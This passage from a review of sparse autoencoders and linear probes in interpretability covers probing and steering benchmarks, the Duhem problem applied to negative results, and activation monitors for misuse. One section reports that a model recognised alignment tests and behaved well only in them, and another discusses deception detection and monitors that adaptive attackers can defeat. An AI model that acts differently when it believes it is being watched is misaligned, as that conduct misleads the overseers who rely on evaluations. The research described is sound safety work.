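They still expected SAEs to help with puzzling model behaviour, and did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and offered four possible explanations of their result without settling on one. They had also become unsure whether an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. They recommended that future work study the method's limitations instead of pursuing slightly better reconstructions at a given sparsity.

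### Many datasets and stronger baselines

Harmful intent might just be an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. (Two of the authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

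An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain any information about the text that the activation lacks. A probe on latents can win only if they make the relevant information easier to find. This hardly matters when there is plenty of good training data, so Kantamneni and colleagues also created four conditions in which it might:

- very few training examples, in some cases only two
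- unbalanced classes, with as little as 5% of the examples in one of them
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- test examples that differ systematically from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language

They wanted to know what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe), boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They picked the best one on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. Choosing by validation score guards against hindsight, since anyone who tries enough SAEs and looks only at test scores will find a few that seem to win.

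With ample, balanced data, an SAE probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. When data were scarce or unbalanced, SAE probes were the best candidate on up to 40 datasets, but adding them still did not meaningfully improve the average. Validation scores are no longer a good guide when labels are wrong or test data are shifted, so for those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

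In one of the failures, a latent was easy to interpret but narrower than the concept Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to detect. The latent, for the phrase "living room", recognised English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues initially used only the last token, and their SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. When they applied Anthropic's method to 60 of the datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines could also use every token,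 through a learned weighting, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Similarly, in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences on which it differed from the labels turned out to be mislabelled. A majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. The researchers then found that logistic regression could identify such errors too, so the result did not show an advantage for SAEs.

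On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression, which was trained on the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones.

Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

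The comparison may have slightly favoured the baselines, because Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 throughout after finding that the baselines did best there. Some concepts may be easier to read from a few latents at another layer. Using other layers could have given SAEs some more wins, but it seems unlikely to have reversed such a consistent result. The researchers called their study a single data point rather than a wholesale critique of SAEs, and added that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

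### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and steering. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers (two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B) from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction.

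Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Amplifying a latent until the answer is about nothing but its concept therefore gives a low score.

The table gives averages over the four layers. *Difference in means* takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. *ReFT-r1*, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns from labelled examples one direction for both detection and steering. *LoRA* is a low-compute form of finetuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

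| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection scores suggest that bad labels caused much of the SAEs' weak performance. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent by its performance on labelled examples instead of by its published label, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries often contained a latent that tracked the concept, but under a different label. They accept that poor labels explain at least part of the weak SAE results. Still, a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the better-chosen latents, so the task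 wasn't very demanding.

Selecting features that detect concepts better did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept can still be poor for producing it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains why this happens with SAEs. A latent's label usually describes the text on which it is active, which may have little to do with the effect of amplifying it. In one example, amplifying a latent active on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as though continuing a phrase that began with "primary". Amplifying another latent, which promoted words such as "hair" without being active on them, produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

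Arad and colleagues amplified each latent on a neutral prompt, measured whether the words its direction should promote became more likely, and discarded latents that had little effect. With the remaining latents, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of Gemma 2 9B used in AxBench, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 on both layers.

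Much of this improvement appeared when Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test, before discarding any latents. The rerun gave scores of 0.293 and 0.387. They suggest that their instructions differed from the original ones or that the judge is unstable. They compared their new SAE scores with the other methods' published scores, which might also have risen in a rerun. Discarding latents also removes the corresponding concepts, so the improved average covers only concepts with an effective latent, while the other methods were tested on all of them.

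In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench with *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They mainly changed the labels and the choice of latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how well a latent's activity predicted the tag, dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also used much sparser SAEs, with about 10 active latents per token, but found that sparsity made little difference.

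They say they also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench used a single strength for all. But Wu and colleagues say AxBench also used a separate strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

With the new labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score on several of the Stack Exchange sites. It still did worse than prompting, so the subtitle is true of baselines such as difference in means but not of prompting, the simplest one. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have done better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

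Their procedure also starts from the latents and keeps those that work, whereas a developer usually starts from a behaviour that needs changing and has to find a suitable latent for it in the dictionary. The experiment shows that some latents steer well when labelled accurately, which AxBench had left in doubt, but it doesn't show how often a developer would find a suitable one.

A single latent is also not always the right unit for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using only the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer. Latents with directions close to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, so when an SAE has split a concept among several latents, it can help to include several of them. This makes SAE steering more effective, but it also relies on a linear probe, the simpler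 tool that SAEs were being compared with.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for everyday products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking what a latent does. When they amplified a latent for China and asked the model what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing.

### Steering in a real audit

Prompting is less suitable for stopping a model from recognising that it is in a test, because a prompt that denies there is a test may itself look like part of one. Anthropic faced this problem before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate fell because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action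 in them.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts by subtracting the model's activations on one from its activations on the other, which takes almost no compute compared with training an SAE. SAEs did not beat this vector, although researchers had developed them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts.

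This is only one case, but it is closer to what interpretability is for than making a model mention baseball. It also has an uncertainty that AxBench lacks. Some of the 8% might be a side effect, because subtracting a vector can disturb a model in other ways. Google DeepMind describe this as a core difficulty for such work. A cleaner direction would therefore be valuable, but they report that SAEs didn't supply a better one.

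### Looking for unknown concepts

In all of these comparisons, someone had chosen the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are much better suited to tasks where the goal is to find out which concepts matter. An example is finding which concepts predict whether people click on a headline, as opposed to detecting whether a text mentions dogs. Even if the answer is a familiar concept such as surprise, the researcher has still discovered that it predicts clicks.

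This would explain the negative results without implying that SAEs are useless. A researcher who already knows the concept can label examples and train a probe on the full activation, or ask for the concept in a prompt. Neither method helps when nobody knows what to look for, but an SAE's dictionary supplies a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs becoming competitive on known concepts too.

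One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses about text, which Movva and colleagues published in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes it in three steps:

1. An SAE turns a vector that represents each document into a list of latents, most of them inactive.
2. A statistical model selects the few latents that best predict the outcome of interest, such as clicks.
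3. A language model compares documents on which a selected latent is strongly active with documents on which it is inactive, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

The latents in such a study can be quite specific. For example, an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress had a latent for criticism of Congress's failure to act.

Testing thousands of latents can also produce many false positives. If a researcher tested 16,000 latents that had nothing to do with the outcome, about 800 would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines a large set of SAE concepts with statistical testing designed for many hypotheses at once. It takes the concepts from an SAE trained on other text, so the data under study don't influence the list of candidates. A latent can also predict the outcome only because it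 tracks something the researcher already knew about. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets the researcher account for such factors when selecting latents.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to recognising text written by AI, where the category is known but the cues that distinguish it are not. The paper reports that cues found with SAEs make strong classifiers, which is evidence that SAEs can find informative patterns. The result gives less support to Peng and colleagues if other ways of searching the same texts would find equally good cues.

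The results of Kantamneni and colleagues are a reason to ask for that comparison. In one of their datasets, which mixed human and AI text, a single latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. They found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The latent had exposed an accident of how the dataset was put together. But when they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was also most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same accident.

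Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages for SAEs in this kind of work. Ready-made labels are available online, which saves time. Latents can also show several accidental cues separately, whereas a probe gives only one direction, which may reveal only the strongest cue. Smith and colleagues similarly weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. This supports using SAEs as a convenient way to find leads, and perhaps as more than a convenience when a dataset has several problems.

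Discoveries of this kind are mostly about texts, but checking an AI system's alignment requires discoveries about the system. An SAE can be good for learning about texts without finding features that the model really uses. Even the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on random networks had latents with accurate labels, and a latent that reliably picks out headlines about protests would be useful to a social scientist whatever its role in the model. Smith and colleagues point out that one could use Gemma's SAEs to search a dataset for problems before using the data to train a probe on a different, larger model.

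SAEs have also led to discoveries about models. Peng and colleagues' other main example is work by Lindsey and colleagues, who investigated which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or after it has written the first line of a poem. (Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs for convenience.) Google DeepMind also credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping researchers extract a hidden goal from a model. They consider SAEs powerful for discovery, but think a researcher who already knows what to study is better off building a dataset for it.

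The evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery is harder to weigh than the evidence against them as probes. People tend to publish the leads that succeeded, so we can't tell from a list of successes how many leads failed or what a simpler method would have found in the same time. A fairer test would be to give two teams the same deadline to find a hidden fact, one team with SAEs and the other with everything except SAEs. Audits of models with planted goals come close to this design.

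## What a single negative result refutes

Smith and colleagues predicted that probes built from a few SAE latents would recognise harmful requests from new sources better than an ordinary linear probe would. They derived this prediction from several beliefs. The SAE probes did worse, so at least one of those beliefs was false, but the result alone doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early 1900s, and philosophers have argued ever since about how far a theory's defenders can use it to explain away failed predictions.

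### Duhem's problem and Quine's

A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravity don't fix where Uranus will be next month. To calculate that, an astronomer has to add *auxiliary assumptions*, for example that only gravity acts on the planets, that the sun is far heavier than they are, and that there are seven of them. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out what follows when such a prediction fails. With T for the theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation, the argument runs:

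- If T and A are both true, then O.
- O is false.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

Logically, a single negative result shows only that the set of assumptions being tested contains at least one error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem on this limit: "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

Astronomers met the problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also off, by less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The discrepancy disappeared only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory.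 Gillies points out that the two anomalies looked much alike before they were resolved. Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be an evasion, but Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to show that it can also lead to a discovery.

Duhem made his claim about physics, and Gillies thinks that even there it doesn't cover every hypothesis. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, for example, is false if enough observed positions of a planet don't lie on an ellipse. Some claims about SAEs can be refuted just as directly. If someone claims that a latent detects any mention of a living room, one French sentence that mentions a living room without activating the latent is enough to refute them. The claim that SAEs find a model's features is more like Newton's theory, because it predicts little without further assumptions.

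Duhem also thought that scientists could often settle such cases by what he called good sense. His example was Biot, who defended the particle theory of light for years by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Biot gave it up when Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Logic didn't force him to, but Duhem thought it would have been unreasonable to hold out any longer.

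Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further. He argued that experience tests the whole of science together, and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. One could dismiss a contrary observation as a hallucination, or even revise the laws of logic. He later called the claim about the whole of science needlessly strong, and said instead that experience tests clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that it may be possible to keep any belief, but that nobody has shown that doing so is always reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't settle the matter, because for Quine the standards of reasonable belief are themselves open to revision.

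The dispute about SAEs doesn't depend on who is right about that. Someone could keep believing that SAEs find a model's features by supposing that every dataset of harmful requests is mislabelled, but nobody proposes this. Researchers are in the position Duhem described, with a short list of assumptions that might be false and a real chance of finding out which one is.

### The premises behind DeepMind's prediction

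After the experiment, Smith and colleagues explained why they had expected the SAE probes to generalise better. With the unstated steps filled in, their prediction needs something like six premises:

1. The model represents text by means of features, which are directions, and only a few are active at a time.
2. Harmful intent, as the datasets label it, is a simple combination of a few of these features.
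3. The SAE has a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each of them.
4. A sparse probe will select those latents and not latents for accidental patterns in the training data.
5. A linear probe on the full activation will rely more on accidental patterns and so generalise worse.
6. The out-of-distribution examples change the accidental patterns but keep the concept the same.

The list doesn't include the claim that looking inside an AI system can show whether it is aligned. The prediction can be derived without that claim, so its failure can't refute the claim by logic alone. Premise 1 comes closest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that networks are mechanisms made of features as a core, though not universal, working assumption of the field. If there were no features at all, that would undermine much more than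 SAEs, but the experiment gives no particular reason to think so.

Premise 5 failed, since the linear probe performed almost as well on the new data. The team had removed accidental patterns from the data, which may have left the linear probe with few to learn. This could explain why the SAE probes didn't outperform the linear probe, but not why they did worse. Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the worse performance.

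### Four explanations of the failure

If harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts, premise 2 is false, and even a perfect SAE would have failed. Smith and colleagues saw two ways to read this. It might be a fundamental problem, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent and even good SAEs wouldn't isolate them. The problem would then extend to all sparse dictionary learning, since transcoders and crosscoders also rely on a few simple pieces. Or harmful intent might be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of whoever labels the data, in which case the task was a poor choice. But then it is surprising that linear probes generalised so well.

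A commenter on the post suggested that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the datasets define it. An SAE that found this concept would have done exactly what interpretability needs, but it could still perform worse than a probe trained on the datasets' labels. Williams and colleagues would call this a question about a representation's *content* (what it is about) rather than its *vehicle* (the direction or pattern that carries the content). They also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition regardless of what someone wants to explain, so a dictionary might be good for one purpose and poor for another.

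The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a different experiment, because the DeepMind team counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it. If a few latents predicted refusals under new jailbreaks as well as a linear probe did, the original labels would probably explain the earlier failure. If the latents did worse again, a fault in the dictionary or the family would become more likely.

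**The SAE learned the concepts badly.** This is a failure of premise 3, and absorption is one way it could happen. The fault would lie with the trained instance or the method, and better training might fix it. Smith and colleagues had already tried some obvious repairs. They trained SAEs on chat data from scratch, continued training existing ones on it, reset some of the latents to learn something new, and mixed in the requests used for the probes. Training on chat data helped by a similar amount whichever way they did it. A careless training run is therefore a less likely explanation, but the method's known defects could still be the cause. One could test this by reducing one defect at a time. If a Matryoshka SAE, for instance, sharply reduced absorption but not the gap to the linear probe, absorption was probably not the cause.

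**The dictionary lacks directions that the probe needed.** Premise 3 fails in this case too. The fault lies with this particular autoencoder if its dictionary was too small, but with the method if the training objective neglects rare features.

In one existing experiment, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction did worse out of distribution than one on the original activation. The probe on the reconstruction could use all the latents at once, so it didn't need the concept to be simple or the selection of latents to be lucky. Neither a complicated concept nor accidental patterns would produce this loss on their own, because an SAE that was otherwise perfect would reconstruct the activation exactly. At least part of the loss therefore seems to come from what the dictionary failed to capture.

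Larger dictionaries could help explain the gap. If the cause is missing directions, the gap should shrink as the dictionary grows, whereas absorption persists at every size researchers have tried. If the gap stopped shrinking well above zero, that would suggest either absorption or something like it, or structure that no sparse set of directions fits, which would be a fault of the whole family of methods.

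**The SAE represents accidental patterns along with the true ones.** This contradicts premise 4. A perfect dictionary could contain a latent for closing brackets alongside the latents for danger and violence, and a probe that selects latents by how well they fit the training data could pick the bracket latent instead. The fault would lie in the assumption that sparse probes generalise well, not in the SAE. Smith and colleagues think SAE probing could be promising after removing latents that look accidental. They had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, but that also helped the linear probe. A more informative experiment would leave the accidental patterns in the training data, have a person remove suspicious latents, and compare the result with a linear probe trained on the same data.

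The team guessed that several of these explanations are partly right. If so, the experiment is some evidence against the SAEs they trained and, less clearly, against the method. It counts against the whole family of methods only under one reading of one explanation.

### Dividing the blame by probability

We can use probability to divide the blame further than logic allows. Dorling (1982) shows how in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, using another case from astronomy. Nineteenth-century astronomers combined Newton's theory with the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter, and got the wrong value for the gradual speeding-up of the moon's motion. Suppose an astronomer had given the theory a probability of 90% and the assumption 60%. By Dorling's calculation, the mismatch should lower the probability of the theory to 89.7%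 and that of the assumption to 0.3%.

The blame falls so unevenly because hardly any serious rival to Newton's theory could explain the moon's motion either, while tidal friction could explain it whichever theory was true. Dorling put the share of rivals that could explain it at 2%, weighted by plausibility. The starting probabilities matter less than one might expect. Even if the theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, they end at 56% and 7%.

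The same reasoning applies to SAEs, here with illustrative numbers. The programme is *viable* if looking inside an AI system can in practice show whether it is aligned, and SAEs *work* if they find the model's features well enough to serve that aim. Suppose the programme is viable with probability 0.6. If it is, SAEs work with probability 0.3, and if it isn't, they never do. Suppose also that a given test has a 0.3 chance of going against SAEs if they work and 0.9 if they don't. After one negative result, the probabilities are as follows.

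| Possibility | Before | Chance of a negative result | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme viable, SAEs work | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 7% |
| Programme viable, SAEs don't work | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.378 | 48% |
| Programme not viable | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 | 45% |

The last column gives each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.792. The probability that SAEs work falls from 18% to about 7%, but the probability that the programme is viable falls only from 60% to about 55%. The second drop is small because a negative result was likely either way, with a probability of 0.72 if the programme is viable and 0.9 if it isn't.

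The most important number is the *link*, the probability that SAEs work if the programme is viable. Only the link varies in the next table, so the programme always starts with a 60% probability of being viable. The last column is for the case where further tests have shown beyond doubt that SAEs don't work.

| Link | SAEs work, before | SAEs work, after | Programme viable, after | Programme viable if SAEs certainly don't work |
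|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 2% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 7% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 16% | 47% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 28% | 38% | 13% |

A method's failure therefore counts heavily against a programme only if the programme had few other ways to succeed, which depends on how one defines the programme. Enumerative safety needs a nearly complete list of what a model represents, and few methods besides sparse autoencoders offered one, so a link of 0.9 might be reasonable for that plan. It would be much too high for pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial understanding to solve particular problems and can use linear probes or steering vectors instead. Marks makes a similar distinction in his comments on Smith and colleagues' post, granting that people who were counting on exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability "probably do have a big update to make".

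### Whether the numbers mean anything

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that calculations like Dorling's are homework problems, in which someone takes the verdict scientists reached and looks for probabilities that justify it. If Dorling's probabilities for Newton's theory and for the assumption about tidal friction are swapped, the same calculation counts against Newton's theory. Mayo concludes that Duhem's problem remains, as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

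Her objection applies to the SAE example too. Nobody could show that the programme's chances were 0.6 rather than 0.2, and anyone who wants a harsher verdict can raise the link to 0.9. But the numbers don't all matter equally, and some are easier to defend than others.

The starting probability of the programme matters least. Write r for the link, a for the chance of a negative result if SAEs work, and b for its chance if they don't. A negative result then multiplies the odds that the programme is viable by

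1 − r(1 − a/b)

which is 0.8 with the original numbers. Someone who starts at 90% should go down to 88%, and someone who starts at 20% should go down to 17%. They will still disagree about the programme, but they can agree on what the result did to it.

Researchers could roughly estimate a and b. On artificial data with known features, they can run a test with a perfect dictionary and see how often the dictionary still loses to a linear probe. For the DeepMind test, 0.3 is probably too low a value for a, because the linear probe did so well that there was almost no room to beat it. If a is 0.6, the probability that SAEs work falls only to 13%, and the programme's to 57%. This fits Smith and colleagues' view that no single negative result should change beliefs much, because it isn't yet clear which tasks suit SAEs best.

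The link between the failure of SAEs and the failure of interpretability as a whole is the hardest part of the argument to defend, because no experiment measures it. People have to argue for its strength from what other methods were available and how many of them shared the assumptions of SAEs. They should also settle on an estimate before the result comes in. Someone who called SAEs the main hope of interpretability, then described them as one option among many after a negative result, has lowered their estimate to protect the programme. Past spending is a poor guide to the link's strength, because a method with a small chance of success can still deserve heavy investment if success would be valuable enough.

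Even if people disagree about the link r, evidence against SAEs can't reduce the programme's odds by a larger fraction than r, because a/b in the formula can't be less than zero. If r is 0.3, the odds fall by at most 30%, however decisive the evidence. A critic who argues from the failure of SAEs alone that interpretability is finished has to defend a link close to 1.

Mayo would rather do without such probabilities and test the auxiliary assumptions separately. She distinguishes having grounds to blame an assumption from merely lacking grounds to clear it. She clears an assumption only when it has passed a *severe* test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there was one. In the case of the moon, she thinks the mismatch alone neither justified condemning Newton's theory nor proved that tidal friction was responsible. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) starts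 from Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories, and likewise argues that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions and use the results to decide what to revise.

By this standard, both sides of the SAE dispute have work to do. Critics can't pin the DeepMind result on the method until they have ruled out a badly chosen task. Defenders who say the task was badly chosen need evidence for that as well, such as a few latents that predict the model's refusals as well as a linear probe does. The Bayesian calculation doesn't replace such experiments, but it does help to show which are worth running. Proof that SAEs don't work would set the programme back a long way if the link is 0.9, but hardly at all if it is 0.1. (Proof that they do work would show that the programme is viable, whatever the link, but with a link of 0.1 the chance that they work is only 6% to begin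 with.)

Both the calculation and the limit assume that the result is evidence about the programme only because it is evidence about whether SAEs work. The DeepMind experiment doesn't quite fit this assumption, because it also included a linear probe that detected harmful intent from the same model's activations almost perfectly.

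## Linear probes and the dispute over what their success shows

The linear probe's success in the DeepMind experiment could be good news for anyone who hopes to check AI systems by looking inside them, because the information was there and easy to extract. But it could also count against interpretability, because extracting the information took no understanding of the model. Marks and Nanda argued about this in the comments on the DeepMind post, and who is right depends partly on what a probe does.

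### How researchers train a probe

Researchers label texts, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe for truth. The probe receives activations and labels, but not the sentences themselves. For example, it might receive the activation for "China is bigger than the Vatican" labelled "true" and the activation for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" labelled "false".

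A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, a simple version computes

s = w·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n + b

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The first line averages the activations, multiplies the average by the weights w entry by entry, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. The second line turns this score into p, an estimated probability that the text has the property. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 on texts with the property and close to 0 on the others. To use the probe, a developer picks a threshold and, for example, blocks any request whose p is above it.

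Picking the threshold means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because they almost never want to block a harmless request.

The labels are usually the hard part. Security experts can tell whether a request asks for help with an attack. But whether a false answer is deceptive depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve, and the text may not show either. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, researchers can't train a deception detector or tell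 how good it is.

### Detecting a property without showing that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose two of the numbers in a model's activations each encode whether a request is harmful, and later layers use only the first. A probe that relied entirely on the second would be just as accurate as one that relied on the first. Like the SAEs trained on random networks, a probe could even succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

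For this reason, Friedman and Duede treat the model's use of a representation as a separate condition. On the account they discuss, a representation counts as a belief only if it is accurate, fits with the model's other representations, applies across different subjects and guides the model's output. A probe's high accuracy on labelled sentences is mostly evidence about the first condition, and it doesn't establish which concept the probe has found. A probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two labels would agree on nearly every sentence in the training data.

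To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the output changes. In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts well but steered the model badly.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, asked how much a monitor depends on the computation that produced the behaviour it is monitoring. In their main experiment, four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, after a hint about which answer the user wanted. A monitor then had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. (The monitors were small trainable additions to the model, which could read its stored states for the whole conversation, so they were more flexible than linear probes.)

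Some monitors read the states from the original conversation. Others read the states the same model computed on an altered version, but still had to predict what happened in the original. On Qwen3-14B, monitors scored an AUROC of 0.96 with the original states, 0.95 when the same words came in a different format, and 0.88 when the request was paraphrased. Across all the models and tasks, the original states added at most 0.014 to the score of the best altered version.

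A monitor can therefore achieve most of its success without the particular computation that led to the answer. But the altered versions still went through the same model, so the result doesn't show that a monitor could work without the model's internals. The original states also helped more when rewording the request changed whether the hint made a difference, which is when the text is the least reliable guide to what the model did.

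### Monitoring what users ask for

The best evidence that probes work in a large deployed model comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to judge the same requests. The test data differed from the training data in several ways, and some test prompts hid a harmful request in over 900,000 tokens of code.

The table gives some of their results. The weighted error averages all the error rates, giving false alarms the extra weight described above. The *window probe* scores each activation with a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the scores within each stretch of 10 tokens, and keeps the highest average.

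| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary requests | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, very long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Window probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |

The linear probe failed on very long prompts because it averages over all tokens. A harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely moves the average. The window probe avoids this problem and performed almost as well as the best language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, since the deployed model computes the activations anyway. The researchers also sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain. This combination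 had a lower error than either model alone, though the error bars were wide.

This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash did. Probes in general remain fragile when the data change, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt.

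*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found similar results for other models. Its simple probes, trained on synthetic conversations, recognised high-stakes situations in real-world datasets with a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as well as medium-sized language models did.

In all of these tasks the relevant information is in the text, so a good reader could find it without the activations. The probes' main advantage is that they take little compute. Finding out whether a model's internals contain something that its text doesn't requires looking at properties such as lying.

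### Detecting lies

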